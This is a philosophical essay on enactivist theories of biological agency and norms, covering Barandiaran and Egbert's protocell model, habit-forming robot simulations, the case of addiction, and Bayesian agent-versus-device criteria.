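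Selection alone does not distinguish agents from other systems. Heating a thin layer of liquid from below can produce regular rolling currents called Bénard cells. Barandiaran says that this pattern selects the motion of its molecules, but he does not count the currents as agents, because they vanish when the heat stops and can do nothing to keep it coming. A bacterium that runs short of sugar can look for more, and Barandiaran holds that it has a reason to do so, because it needs to eat.

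## Can a norm come from what a system needs to keep going?

Lack of sugar is bad for a bacterium because it starves, but nothing that happens to a stone is bad for the stone. Enactivists, including Barandiaran and colleagues in their 2009 definition, base their account of norms on this difference and conclude that a precarious system ought to do what keeps it going, regardless of what anyone else wants from it. Jonas wrote in 1968 that an organism's identity depends on "something which has to be done in order to stay on at all".

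Enactivists therefore have to specify the standard set by a system's needs precisely enough to tell when the system meets it. They also have to explain why a system that falls short has done something wrong rather than merely been unlucky. A mathematical model can help with the specification, but the explanation needs a philosophical argument.

### Why bare survival is too coarse a standard

In the 1950s the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby described organisms by their essential variables, such as body temperature and water content, which must stay within limits if the organism is to live. These limits define a region of viability, and the obvious norm is to stay inside it, but an organism meets this norm equally well whatever it does while alive. A hungry bacterium is still inside the region whether it swims towards sugar or away from it. Autopoiesis has the same defect as a source of norms,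 because a network either continues to produce itself or stops. On such a view, Barandiaran (2025) writes in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, "There is no wrong that is not immediate death."

Di Paolo (2005) proposed adaptivity as the remedy in *Autopoiesis, Adaptivity, Teleology, Agency*. When an adaptive system comes close enough to the limit of its viability, it distinguishes tendencies that would carry it towards the limit from those that would carry it away, and it acts to weaken or reverse the dangerous ones before it crosses the limit. For example, an adaptive bacterium responds to a falling sugar supply while it still has enough sugar to survive.

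Adaptivity does not follow from autopoiesis. A cell might survive a hot spell only because its membrane happens to be tough, but it is adaptive to heat only if it monitors the change and compensates for it. Di Paolo argues that events differ in meaning for an organism only if it responds to them differently in this way. These differences in response also make it possible for an organism to be doing better or worse while it is still alive.

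Barandiaran and Egbert (2013), in *Norm-Establishing and Norm-Following in Autonomous Agency*, accept this approach but find the definition hard to apply, because it does not specify how close to the limit is close enough or how to measure a tendency. They also note that some modellers set the limits of viability by hand and studied how a simulated creature stayed within them, while others derived the limits from a simulated metabolism but gave it no behaviour. Even in models that combined behaviour with limits derived from a metabolism, including some of their own, the limits were rather trivial, such as the point at which the membrane bursts, whereas real organisms usually lose the ability to sustain themselves well before they fall apart.

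### A protocell in one equation

Barandiaran and Egbert therefore modelled a protocell, a much simplified cell, with only two variables. [A] is the concentration of all the chemicals in its metabolism taken together. [F] is the concentration of food, which stands for all the matter and energy the metabolism uses. The chemicals in A are autocatalysts, meaning that they promote the production of more A. There are three reactions:

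- production: 2A + F → 3A
- the reverse reaction: 3A → 2A + F
- decay: A → waste

The rate at which [A] changes is

d[A]/dt = −kb[A]³/6 + kf[F][A]²/2 − kd[A]

where the first term describes the reverse reaction, the second production and the third decay. The constants are kb = 0.45, kf = 1 and kd = 1. If someone holds [F] at 1.4, [A] stops changing at three values: 0, about 1.76 and about 7.57. The lowest and highest are stable, so [A] returns to them after a small disturbance. The middle value is unstable. From just below it [A] falls to zero, and from just above it [A] climbs to 7.57.

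Putting some values into the equation shows how the cell's fate depends on both variables:

| [A] | [F] | d[A]/dt | What happens if [F] stays fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.4 | +3.125 | [A] rises to 7.57 |
| 10 | 1.4 | −15 | [A] falls to 7.57 |
| 1 | 1.4 | −0.375 | [A] falls to 0 |
| 5 | 1.0 | −1.875 | [A] falls to 0 |

The cell with [A] = 1 dies even though it is surrounded by as much food as the cells that survive. Production requires two units of A to meet, so its rate falls with the square of [A], while the rate of decay falls only in proportion to [A]. When [A] is too low, the cell cannot use its food fast enough to replace the A that decays.

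There is also a minimum amount of food. Apart from death at [A] = 0, the equilibria are the solutions of

0.075[A]² − 0.5[F][A] + 1 = 0

This quadratic has real solutions only if [F] is at least 2√0.3, or about 1.095. With less food, A decays faster than it can replace itself, whatever its concentration, so death is the only stable state.

Barandiaran and Egbert use these results to divide the states of a living cell into three regions:

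- In the viable region, the cell approaches the living equilibrium if [F] stays as it is.
- In the precarious region, the cell is alive but will die if [F] stays as it is. It can recover if [F] rises in time.
- In the terminal region, the cell is still alive but will die however [F] changes.

With [A] = 5, the cell is viable at [F] = 1.4 and precarious at [F] = 1.0. In the precarious region, the cell is doing badly but can still recover, a condition that a simple boundary lacked. The reactions themselves determine the line between viable and precarious. The terminal region has a weaker basis, because under the equation alone a large enough jump in [F] would rescue any cell with some A left. Barandiaran and Egbert therefore have to assume a limit on how [F] can change. They suggest that a real membrane would impose one by restricting how much food enters, but the model has no membrane.

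### The normative field

A cell in the precarious region needs more food, and how much more depends on its state. It becomes viable once [F] rises above 1.095 if [A] = 5, above 1.3 if [A] = 2, and above 2.15 if [A] = 1. A cell with plenty of A also has more time before its decline becomes irreversible. Barandiaran and Egbert combine these facts in what they call the normative field. For each point in the precarious region, the field gives the smallest constant increase in [F] that would return the cell to the viable region before it became terminal. On a graph, the field appears as arrows that are longer where the need is more urgent. In the viable region the field is zero, because the cell doesn't have to do anything.

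Barandiaran later explained why the field measures a steady rate of change. An animal that has not eaten for a while has to start eating soon enough and keep eating, though it does not have to make up the whole shortfall at once. If the norm required only that the animal end up fed, the animal would not violate it by waiting until the last moment at which eating could still save it.

Barandiaran and Egbert define behaviour as following the norm if its effect correlates positively with the normative field. In this model, behaviour follows the norm if it raises [F] when the cell is precarious. The definition concerns the direction of the effect, so a cell can follow the norm but move too slowly to survive. Barandiaran calls this subfunction. He distinguishes it from malfunction, in which a process works against the norm or at random, and from non-function, in which the process does nothing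 when the organism needs it. For example, temperature regulation is subfunctional if a feverish body cools itself too slowly, and it malfunctions if the body heats itself further when it needs to cool.

He also revised the definition of the field, because some systems may have no viable region. Suppose the protocell bursts when [A] rises above a threshold that is lower than the living equilibrium. Any constant supply of food then kills the cell by starvation or bursting, and it survives only by alternating between eating more and eating less. The revised field gives the smallest steady change that keeps a system from irreversible disintegration, whether or not it has a safe state to reach.

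### Two simulations of swimming towards food

Barandiaran and Egbert then let the cell move. They placed it on a surface where food was most concentrated at one point and thinned out in all directions. They ran two simulations with different movement rules.

The first rule imitates the way *E. coli* alternates between straight runs and random tumbles. Every 0.01 time units, the cell compares the current food concentration with the previous one. It runs unless the concentration seems to have fallen, in which case it tumbles and then runs for at least 0.1 time units. The comparison includes a random error with a standard deviation of 0.01, so the cell sometimes runs when the concentration has fallen or tumbles when it hasn't.

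Barandiaran and Egbert show three cells that started at different distances from the peak and moved for 5 time units, or 500 steps. One drifted slightly away from the food at first, and its [A] had fallen to about 2 by the time it turned round. It followed the norm from then on, but it became terminal before it could reach enough food, and it died. Another cell started in the precarious region, swam towards the food, strayed away from it, and then reached the viable region. It left that region once before returning to stay. They describe its two detours as mistakes. The third cell also survived. They present the three paths as typical and give no survival rates, so the simulation illustrates the definitions but does not measure how well the strategy works.

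The second rule removes chance. The cell always moves straight towards the peak, at a speed proportional to its distance x from it:

- [F] = 2e^(−x²)
- dx/dt = −0.1x

Together these imply that d[F]/dt = 0.2[F] ln(2/[F]). Position doesn't appear in this equation, so the cell's fate depends only on its starting values of [A] and [F]. Every cell moves toward the peak, where [F] = 2, but it may not arrive in time.

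A cell that starts with [A] = 5 and [F] = 1.0 would die if it stayed where it was. If it climbs, [F] passes 1.095 after about 0.7 time units, while [A] is still above 4, and the cell recovers. But a cell whose [A] has fallen to 1 dies wherever it is, because even at the peak it would need an [A] of about 1.09 to grow. Barandiaran and Egbert divide the precarious region into an adaptive region, from which climbing saves the cell, and a futile region, from which it does not. Unlike the viable region, these two depend on how the cell moves and where the food is. A faster cell, or one in a richer environment, would have a larger adaptive region with the same metabolism.

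### Following a norm blindly

The simulated cells respond to [F] but not to [A]. They swim towards food whether they are starving or have plenty, which works only because more food is always good for them in this model. The cell's metabolism determines what it needs, but a separate mechanism controls where it swims. Barandiaran and Egbert acknowledge that such a system follows its norm "blindly" and doubt whether it is fully an agent. They also call norms virtual, meaning that the normative field describes what would happen to the cell under various conditions but does not push it anywhere.

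*The Challenge of Normativity* (2025), which focuses on this gap, argues that behaviour is normative only if the system can detect, at the time, which available direction is better for it, and responds to that. Past selection or good luck is not enough. Humans, for instance, would do well to avoid high levels of radiation, but they cannot sense it, so without a detector the norm has no influence on where they walk. The paper compares the protocell with two other minimal models by this standard.

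One example comes from experiments in ecological psychology, which studies perception and action as relations between an animal and its surroundings. Researchers put metal beads in a shallow layer of oil and applied 26,000 volts. After about 40 seconds the beads formed a branching tree attached to the edge of the dish. Such trees repair themselves when damaged, change shape to get round obstacles, and sweep back and forth across the oil, collecting electric charge. The researchers suggest that a tree obeys the norm "behave so as to persist". But the trees also move towards states in which they produce entropy faster, which roughly means dissipating the supplied energy faster. The proposed explanation is a general tendency of systems far from equilibrium, and the tree's survival may be only a side effect in this particular dish. Unlike the protocell, the beads respond flexibly to a real gradient,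 but it is doubtful whether the tree is an individual with needs of its own.

The other model is the autogen, a hypothetical molecular system devised by the anthropologist Terrence Deacon. It combines two chemical processes, one in which catalysts produce one another and one in which molecules assemble into a shell. The catalysts produce the shell molecules as a by-product, and the shell keeps the catalysts from drifting apart. If the shell breaks, the catalysts produce more shell molecules, which rebuild it. Each process therefore prevents the other from running to completion. This gives the autogen a better claim to individuality than the tree of beads. However, *The Challenge of Normativity* points out that the autogen can do little except rebuild itself, and that only selection among many random combinations of molecules explains why its two processes fit together.

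The paper itself proposes that a simple organism can follow its norms by proxy. The organism need not detect its own viability if it responds to something that usually goes with viability, such as sugar, and if the processes that constitute the organism direct this response. This second condition distinguishes a bacterium from a device that happens to roll towards sugar.

Barandiaran and Egbert had already suggested satisfying it by making the swimming depend on [A] as well as [F]. They call this metabolism-based chemotaxis, and they cite experiments that found chemotaxis depends on metabolism in many species of bacteria. *The Challenge of Normativity* replies that this research has not yet described a real system in which the processes that set the norms also guide the behaviour. Both could be right, because an experiment can show that metabolism affects how a bacterium swims without showing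 that the effect tracks the cell's overall needs.

### Norms from evolutionary history

Most philosophers who want to explain biological norms scientifically look to evolution instead. On the selected-function account, whose best-known defender is Ruth Millikan, a trait is supposed to do whatever natural selection favoured it for doing. A heart that cannot pump is defective because hearts spread through past populations by pumping. This account allows for failure, since the history of hearts is the same whether or not a particular heart works. It can also explain the blind protocell's real counterparts. Barandiaran and Egbert grant that researchers generally credit natural selection with tuning a bacterium's sensors and flagella so that its swimming serves its metabolism.

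Enactivists reverse the order of explanation, holding that selection favoured a trait because it already helped keep organisms going. Barandiaran gives several reasons to prefer this order. On the selected-function account, a helpful new mutation has no function yet, however much the organism depends on it, because it has no history of selection. The account also gives no way to judge the parts of an organism whose ancestry is unknown. And past selection affects how an organism works now only through the organisation it left behind. He also suspects the account of circularity, because it seems to need functions in order to explain why selection favoured a trait. This last charge is weaker, since a defender can say that selection favoured hearts for an effect, pumping, which became their function only afterwards.

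The enactivist view has to exclude lucky benefits without appealing to ancestry. Barandiaran imagines a farmer who unconsciously feeds brown-eyed rabbits more because their eyes remind him of an old girlfriend. The eye colour helps the rabbits survive, but it is odd to say that its function is to charm the farmer. He excludes this case by arguing that a trait has a function only if the rest of the organism depends on its working in that way, as the other organs depend on the heart's pumping.

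Reproduction is a harder case. Pacific salmon swim upstream, spawn and die. Selection explains this behaviour, but the journey does not help the individual salmon survive. Barandiaran notes that the organisational account could also be applied to life cycles and lineages. That might give the journey a function, but the norm would then come from the persistence of the lineage rather than the needs of the individual fish.

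The two accounts conflict less than their defenders sometimes suggest. Barandiaran accepts that evolution explains how organisms came to have parts that work together well, and denies only that it explains what makes their working well or badly a matter of norms. The choice between the accounts still matters a good deal for testing agency. If history sets the norm, an investigator has to know a system's ancestry to tell whether it is acting, whereas if present organisation sets it, she can in principle examine the system alone.

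### From "needs" to "ought"

David Hume observed that statements about how things are do not seem to entail any statement about how they ought to be. Barandiaran and Egbert respond with an idea from Kant, that norms are conditions of possibility. If everybody always lied, people could not communicate, so telling the truth is a norm of communication. Likewise, the protocell could not exist without enough food, so getting food is a norm for the protocell.

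This argument shows that if the cell is to persist, [F] must rise. To conclude that the cell ought to seek food, we must also assume that persisting is its goal. Enactivists reply that a cell can't give up persistence as it might give up other goals, because a cell that doesn't persist can't have any goals. Barandiaran adds that any organism we can observe must already have met the conditions of its existence. But the same is true of Villalobos and Ward's candle flame, and enactivists don't infer that the flame ought to find oxygen.

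The protocell raises the same difficulty. Its equation would equally describe a suitable chemical reaction in a beaker, which would have the same viable region and normative field. Barandiaran and Egbert concede that a single autocatalytic reaction arguably isn't an individual and that their model captures only normativity, not individuality. So the model provides a way to measure what a system needs once there is a system whose needs count, but it can't establish that those needs are norms. For that, enactivists have to rely on individuality.

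### Are the norms only dispositions?

Some critics who share much of the enactivist outlook think that talk of norms is a mistake at this level. Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo argue in *The only wrong cell is the dead one* that dispositions explain the same facts. A disposition is a tendency to behave in a certain way in certain circumstances, and it exists even when nothing triggers it. Sugar, for example, is soluble in water even while it is still wrapped. They hold that a bacterium simply has a disposition to swim towards sugar.

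Their example of a real norm involves Manolo, a heavy smoker who tends to light a cigarette whenever he sees one. A doctor warns him that he is likely to develop a lung disease, and he realises he must stop. He still has the urge to smoke, but he doesn't act on it because of the norm. Nobody can correct a bacterium this way, and its only dispositions are those that help it survive or helped its ancestors. The warning presumably works on Manolo because he is also disposed to fear illness, so the contrast is less sharp than it looks. The example does show that people can recognise a standard they are failing to meet.

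Heras-Escribano and colleagues take their main argument from the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who has learned to add 2 correctly with numbers below 1000 is asked for 1000 + 2. He answers 1004 and insists that he is going on as before, because he took the rule to be "add 2 up to 1000, 4 up to 2000". His interpretation fits every example he has seen. If following a rule meant acting in line with one's own interpretation of it, any answer could count as correct, and "correct" would lose its meaning. They conclude that a rule needs a standard outside the individual, which only a community can provide. On this view, a bacterium may fail to survive, but it has no norms because it cannot distinguish being right from seeming right.

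The later paper *Enactivism, action and normativity* (Heras-Escribano, Noble and de Pinedo, 2015) explains that the community need not watch over every act. Robinson Crusoe can name the trees on his island and use the names consistently, because others could in principle learn his practice. But before someone can correct herself alone, she has to learn from other people that what seems correct may be wrong. The paper also objects more generally that facts of any kind cannot ground norms. On this view, to say that a bacterium is searching for food is to interpret its behaviour, not to report a further fact about it.

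The normative field offers an answer to the pupil's paradox. Barandiaran calculates the norm for a process by holding that process fixed and working out what the rest of the organism requires of it. The standard for swimming therefore comes from metabolism, so a cell cannot make a way of swimming correct just by swimming that way. Being right also differs from seeming right in the simulations, since a cell with a faulty reading keeps going when it should turn, although it has no way to discover the error.

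The simulations also count against Heras-Escribano and colleagues' claim that nobody can distinguish a cell that fails through its own behaviour from one that fails because its surroundings are hostile. In the model, a cell that swims away from food goes against the field, whereas one that climbs steadily and dies in the futile region does not.

Barandiaran suggests that one could treat the organisational account as a special kind of dispositional account, because it concerns what a trait tends to bring about. But he thinks it adds a way to tell good performance from bad, which a list of dispositions lacks. A bacterium that swims towards sugar and a mutant that swims away from it both act on their dispositions, and only the needs of their metabolism explain why the mutant's behaviour is bad for it.

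The remaining dispute is partly about the word "norm". Heras-Escribano and colleagues accept that a cell's behaviour is goal-directed and that processes can have conditions of success and failure. They reserve "norm" for standards that an agent could recognise and be held to. The 2009 definition could still hold with the weaker word "goal", as long as the conditions of success came from the system's own organisation. Enactivists would then have to give up the claim that a bacterium *ought* to swim towards sugar in the same sense that Manolo ought to stop smoking. The general objection that facts cannot ground norms would still apply to anyone who kept the stronger claim.

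### Norms that do not serve the individual

Even if self-maintenance explains a bacterium's norms, people follow many norms that do nothing to keep them alive. Enactivists usually answer that people have a social identity as well as a biological one, and that social norms maintain it. Mojica (2021), in *The enactive naturalization of normativity*, argues that this does not explain how an individual whose basic concern is to maintain itself could be moved by norms that belong to no individual, or how people could acquire habits that make no difference to who they are.

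She proposes to separate the agent's point of view from the criteria by which its interactions succeed or fail. The agent still needs the kind of point of view enactivists describe, which depends on its being a self-maintaining individual. But the criteria come from whichever self-maintaining system the interaction belongs to, which may not be the agent. For example, some enactivists regard a conversation as a process that can sustain itself for a while. A remark that ends the conversation fails by the conversation's criteria, even if it does the speaker no harm and the speaker wants to leave.

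Enactivists can instead look for further levels of self-maintenance. Barandiaran holds that norms can conflict within one organism, but only once a new level of autonomy has emerged, such as a multicellular, sensorimotor or social one. This view ties every norm to something that maintains itself, but it does not yet answer Mojica's question of how a norm at one level comes to motivate an individual at another.

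Her proposal keeps much of the self-maintenance criterion. A norm must still come from a self-maintaining system, and only a self-maintaining individual can act on it. A thermostat is still not an agent, even if a self-sustaining household depends on it, because it has no point of view in this sense. But the 2009 definition also required an agent to produce its own norms, and her proposal drops that requirement.

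## Can habits sustain themselves as living cells do?

Much of what people and animals do makes no difference to whether they stay alive. A surfer can ride a wave well or badly, but her metabolism would work just as well if she had stayed on the beach. If bodily needs were the only source of norms, a clumsy turn would not be a failure. Digestion raises the opposite problem. It serves the body and adjusts to what she has eaten, but we wouldn't normally call it one of her actions.

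Mojica dealt with such cases by letting norms come from self-maintaining systems other than the agent. Barandiaran and several colleagues instead look for another self-maintaining system in the agent's own life, made of habits rather than chemical reactions. They call its organisation sensorimotor autonomy, where "sensorimotor" means that perceiving and moving form a single loop. Kiverstein, Kirchhoff and Froese (2022), in *The Problem of Meaning*, argue that stable patterns of this kind can ground norms and goals much as metabolism does. If they are right, the surfer's turn can fail by a standard that is her own and unrelated to survival.

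### Habits that depend on one another

Psychologists have often treated a habit as a learned link between a stimulus and a response. *Modeling habits as self-sustaining patterns of sensorimotor behavior* (Egbert and Barandiaran, 2014) recounts a standard experiment in which rats short of salt take the familiar route to water instead of the route to the saltiest water. Enactivists use the word more broadly, for any pattern of perceiving and moving that persists because the agent keeps exercising it. For example, a Londoner looks right before crossing the road. The traffic, her neck muscles and the connections in her brain all support this pattern, and every crossing strengthens it. If she moves to Paris, the traffic no longer supports it and it may fade.

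Habits also depend on one another. A pianist who changes her fingering to fix one passage may find that she can no longer play the next. In a 2017 book, Di Paolo, Thomas Buhrmann and Barandiaran describe a network of habits in which exercising any one can help or harm the viability of the rest. On this view, the basic norm is to preserve one's ability to behave coherently. For example, someone wearing goggles that make everything look upside down reaches for a cup and misses. Her body is unharmed, but her looking and reaching no longer fit together, and she keeps adjusting until they do.

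### A robot that wears paths

Egbert and Barandiaran built a simulation to show how a habit could maintain itself. They compare the process to people crossing a field on foot. Each walker tramples the grass, which makes the next walker more likely to take the same path, and the grass grows back wherever people stop walking. In the simulation, the field is an abstract space in which each point represents one combination of a robot's sensor readings and motor settings. They call this space an iterant deformable sensorimotor medium, deformable because the robot's behaviour alters it and iterant because repetition strengthens the alterations.

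As the robot moves, its state traces a path through this space. The program then does the following:

1. It places markers, called nodes, along the path wherever there are few already. Each node records the robot's state at that moment, how the state was changing, and a weight that starts at zero.
2. After ten time units, it lets the node influence the motors. When the robot returns to a similar state, nearby nodes make the motors change as they changed before, and also pull the robot's state back towards the recorded one.
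3. It steadily reduces the weight of every node, and increases the weight of any node that the robot's state comes close to.

If r is the distance between the robot's present state and a node, and w is the node's weight, the rules are:

- nearness: d = 2 / (1 + e^(1000r²))
- strength: ω = 2 / (1 + e^(−0.0025w))
- change of weight: dw/dt = 10d − 1

The motors follow a weighted average of the nodes' influences, in which each node's share is proportional to its nearness to the robot's current state (d) times its weight factor (ω). Every sensor and motor value runs from 0 to 1. Nearness is 1 at the node itself, about 0.15 at a distance of 0.05, and almost 0 at 0.1, so a node gains weight only while the robot's state is within about 0.054 of it. After 1,000 time units without a revisit, a new node has about 15 per cent of the influence of a fresh node in the same place, so fresher nodes override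 it.

In the simplest test, Egbert and Barandiaran drove a robot back and forth on one side of a light for 20 time units, then let the nodes control it. The robot kept oscillating at about the same distance and rhythm, and quickly resumed the pattern when they moved it back to its starting point. They also trained two-wheeled robots to approach or avoid a light, and the behaviour lasted longer than the nodes would have without reinforcement. The nodes lasted because they kept leading the robot back to them and so were reinforced. Without any training, a robot that started with 5,000 nodes scattered along random paths settled into five recognisable patterns, one of which took it round the light in a square with rounded corners.

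Egbert and Barandiaran (2022), in *Using enactive robotics to think outside of the problem-solving box*, brought the model closer to living things by letting nodes disappear. A new node has a weight of 1,000 and loses 5 per time unit, so it vanishes after 200 time units without a visit. Where active nodes are scarce, the motors change at random until the robot happens upon behavior it can repeat. Nodes therefore last only if the robot's state keeps returning to them, and it keeps returning because the nodes steer the motors. Egbert and Barandiaran compare this mutual dependence to the one between a cell's membrane and its metabolism.

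The loop also includes the body and the environment. Egbert and Barandiaran compared 50 robots whose sensors worked roughly like eyes with 50 whose sensors worked roughly like ears, and found that robots with the same kind of sensor had more similar motor activity than robots with different kinds. The medium, however, has the same role as the permanent catalyst in the 1974 model of autopoiesis. The programmers supply the medium, it never wears out, and no habit produces it.

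### The test against the 2009 conditions

In *Investigations of an Adaptive and Autonomous Sensorimotor Individual*, Matthew Egbert (2018) applied the 2009 conditions to a simple simulated robot controlled by a medium of this kind, to find out whether anything in the simulation is an agent. The candidates were self-maintaining structures in the robot's sensorimotor activity. The robot itself was not a candidate because its parts stay together whatever it does. Egbert argues that some of the structures are autonomous individuals and that they adapt to changes in the environment in ways that benefit their own viability.

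The claim of individuality depends on the loop between nodes and behaviour, but an investigator still has to find the habits. In 2014 Egbert and Barandiaran sorted the patterns by eye from plots of the robot's movements. In 2022 they looked for sets of nodes that the robot visited repeatedly. The later method is closer to what the condition requires because it follows the loop itself rather than how similar the shapes look.

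Establishing that a habit regulates its interactions by a norm is harder, since this requires both interactional asymmetry and normativity. Egbert highlights how these two conditions interact, and compares the adaptation he found with two forms of bacterial chemotaxis. The first does not respond to the organism's own state, like the protocell's swimming towards food. The second is metabolism-based, and Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010) had simulated it in a very simple protocell in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*. In *Adaptation from interactions between metabolism and behaviour*, Egbert (2023) calls the second form "self-sensitive", because the organism keeps behaving the same way only while it is healthy.

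The habits in the published models fall between these two forms. The nodes that make up a habit also steer the robot, whereas a separate mechanism steered the blind protocell. But a node doesn't steer more strongly as it fades. Its influence shrinks under the 2014 rules, and under the 2022 rules it stays the same until the node vanishes. Some habits may still have a shape that brings the robot back before the habit vanishes. To establish that this is regulation and not luck, an investigator would have to show that the habit's decline caused the robot's return.

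### Stable, or better off?

A marble in a bowl rolls back to the bottom when someone pushes it, but being at the bottom isn't good for the marble. The bowl keeps its shape however long the marble is away, whereas a habit disappears if the robot stays away from it. Egbert and Barandiaran conclude that a habit has a problem of its own, since it must recur or cease to exist. They contrast it with a self-driving car that takes a hungry passenger to dinner, because the hunger is the passenger's problem, not the car's.

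Their comparison of habits with paths in grass counts against this conclusion. Like a habit, a path across a university lawn fades without use and guides the people who keep it open. Yet nothing bad happens to the path when people stop using it. Paths and habits both have a condition for continuing, but Hume's gap between such a condition and an "ought" remains, just as it did for the protocell.

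Defenders of sensorimotor autonomy have partly conceded this. In 2014 Egbert and Barandiaran left open whether one habit is enough for agency. More recently, Barandiaran and Rama answered in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that a single habit "resembles more a parasite than a proper subject", and that only a complex web of habits gives rise to norms in the proper sense. The web is a better candidate because someone can give up one habit to save others, whereas a path can do nothing comparable. For example, a runner with bad knees might take up swimming to keep her early mornings and her circle of friends.

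But the simulations offer less support for a network of interdependent habits than for a single self-maintaining habit. The 2022 robots each developed several habits, and Egbert and Barandiaran argue that each habit maintains itself. They do not show that the habits would collapse without one another, and they leave the problem of maintaining a whole network to future work.

### Addiction

The comparison with a parasite suits addiction well. Heras-Escribano and colleagues give the example of Manolo, a heavy smoker. Each cigarette makes him more likely to light the next, and his lungs would be better off if the pattern ended. *The Enactive Approach to Habits* applies the enactive concept to bad habits and addiction. *The Clinical Concept of Opioid Addiction Since 1877* also recommends an enactive account, partly because such an account treats processes outside the brain as part of the disorder.

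Manolo walks to the tobacconist on purpose and finds another shop if the first is shut, but the result harms his body. A criterion based only on metabolism implies, absurdly, that he isn't acting, because it counts a change as regulation only if it tends to maintain his metabolism. The wider 2009 definition avoids this problem because it requires only that a modulation help to maintain some of the processes that constitute the system, and Manolo's habits can be among them.

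It is less clear which norm is Manolo's own. If he stops smoking, his body will last longer but the habit will end. His other habits may not settle the matter, because some of them may depend on smoking. Perhaps he takes his breaks with other smokers and calms himself with a cigarette before difficult phone calls. In a severe addiction, most of a person's day can be organized around getting and using the drug, and preserving her network of habits then requires the drug. *Agency From a Radical Embodied Standpoint* quotes an enactivist description of habits, according to which preserving a person's "habitual identities" guides much of what she perceives, thinks and does. This describes the pull of an addiction fairly well, but it gives her no reason to resist that pull.

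One reply is that sensorimotor norms are nested within the life of the body, as *Attention is all they need* (2024) puts it, so a habit that kills the body destroys the whole network. But if survival always takes precedence, sensorimotor norms lose the independence that was the reason for introducing them. Surfing in heavy seas or giving one's life for a cause would then always be a mistake.

James and Froese (2025) offer a more flexible account, in which habits, identities and the stories people tell about themselves are forms of organisation at several scales, and deliberate change means bringing these scales into line. Manolo's resolution to quit belongs to his story about himself, and he fails to act on it because his habits are still organised around smoking. This explains why the conflict is within one person and not between a person and an invader. It does not determine whether his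 habits or his story should change, since Manolo could also end the conflict by deciding that he is a smoker and doesn't mind dying young.

The robots cannot help settle this because they have no metabolism. Egbert and Barandiaran also deliberately left out rewards and punishments, though they planned to add variables such as blood sugar to study how healthy and unhealthy habits form. In real addiction, the levels are also hard to separate. Withdrawal can make a person physically ill, so the body helps sustain the habit that damages it.

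### Whirlpools, flames and fashions

If a pattern of behaviour can be an agent, other self-sustaining patterns might qualify too. A whirlpool keeps water moving in the way that sustains the whirlpool. A candle flame melts the wax that feeds it, and a fashion lasts because people copy others who follow it. *A Matter of Time* (2026) groups the 2009 definition with theories that equate agency with adaptive self-stabilisation. It warns that the concept of agency can't distinguish agents from other things if it applies wherever an observer can identify a preferred state. The 2009 definition doesn't let an observer choose the state, so the warning doesn't apply to it directly, but its defenders still have to explain why a whirlpool doesn't qualify.

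Barandiaran and Rama argue that vortices and convection cells are relatively simple, whereas an organism makes its own constituents and actively distinguishes itself from its environment. This criterion of self-production excludes whirlpools, because a whirlpool does not make its own water. Simulated habits are harder to exclude, because the robot's own movements create the nodes. Flames are also harder to exclude, because combustion continually produces the heat and many of the reactive molecules that keep it going. Barandiaran and Rama acknowledge that this point is debated.

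A better reason to exclude flames is that they do not regulate themselves. Barandiaran excluded tornadoes for a similar reason, and Kiverstein and colleagues likewise distinguish a bacterium from a pair of pendulums that swing into step. An observer can describe each pendulum as inferring the state of the other, but neither can actively change its relation to its surroundings. A candle flame keeps burning the same way until the wax runs out. A forest fire does reach new fuel, but its spread depends on the wind and the trees, not on how close it is to going out.

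This test also casts doubt on the simpler habits. When Egbert and Barandiaran moved their robot, it returned to its old rhythm, which looks more like a whirlpool re-forming after someone stirs it than like a bacterium searching for food. They said in 2014 that they had not yet explored in detail how habits adapt, so the case for simulated habits depends heavily on Egbert's later argument that some of them do adapt. The case for human networks of habits is stronger. Someone who breaks her right wrist may learn to write with her left hand, and so keep up all the activities that depend on writing.

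Fashions are the closest case, because enactivists already extend the concept of habit to social life. *Towards modelling social habits* (Bedia, Heras-Escribano and colleagues, 2019) proposes simulating social habits with robots, and *Coenhabiting Interpersonal Inter-Identities in Recurrent Social Interaction* applies the concept to people who interact repeatedly. A fashion sustains itself about as well as a path across a lawn does. Its followers regulate their own behaviour, but rarely because the fashion is in decline, so the fashion fails the test that excludes flames. A monastic order that recruits harder when its numbers fall comes much nearer to passing. Whether it passes depends on whether the regulation belongs to the order or only to the monks who run it.

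## How do goal-pursuit criteria decide that something is an agent?

Under the goal-pursuit criterion, a monastic order counts as an agent if treating it as something that wants to survive makes its recruiting easier to predict. The criterion doesn't require deciding whether the order itself or its monks carry out the regulation.

Most formal versions of the criterion start from Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer predicts that a system will do whatever its supposed beliefs and desires make rational. In the physical stance, the observer instead predicts behaviour from the laws of physics and the system's physical make-up. An observer can take either stance towards anything, but which is more useful depends on the system. Newton's laws predict that a thrown stone will follow a parabola, which we could not work out just by supposing that the stone wants to reach the ground. Physics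 is no practical help in predicting that a person with a toothache will go to the dentist, but her beliefs and desires give us reason to expect the visit.

On Dennett's view, we are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if we take this criterion seriously, the usefulness of ascribing agency to AI systems is good evidence that they really are intentional agents. But "useful" is about as vague as Rosenblueth and colleagues' "may be interpreted", and an observer might find it useful to ascribe beliefs and desires to a system only because she knows little physics. Several groups of researchers have therefore tried to replace this criterion with one that can be calculated.

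### Agent or device?

Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two ways of describing a system that receives an input and returns an output at each step. A device description specifies directly which output follows from the inputs and outputs so far. An agent description specifies a function that the system tries to maximise, and the observer works out which outputs would maximise it. The observer begins with many descriptions of each kind and gives each a prior weight w. She then calculates how probable the observed behaviour is under each kind:

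- devices: M_d = Σ w_d · P(outputs | inputs, device d)
- agents: M_g = Σ w_u · P(outputs | inputs, agent with goal u)
- by Bayes' rule: P(agent | behaviour) = M_g / (M_g + M_d)

The last line assumes that agent and device are equally likely beforehand. Each agent in the second line takes one of the best available actions with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε, and the observer averages over different values of ε.

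An illustrative calculation, not from the paper, shows how an agent description can be more probable than a device description. Suppose an object makes a detour round a wall to reach one square of a five-by-five grid. An agent description specifies only the goal square, so if every square is equally likely, the right goal has a prior of 1/25. A device description is a table that lists a move for each situation the object meets. With six situations and four possible moves in each, there are 4⁶ = 4096 such tables, and the right one has a prior of 1/4096. If both descriptions predict the path equally well and no others fit it, the odds favour the agent description by 4096 to 25, or about 164 to 1. With only two situations, there would be 16 tables, and the odds would favour the device description by 25 to 16.

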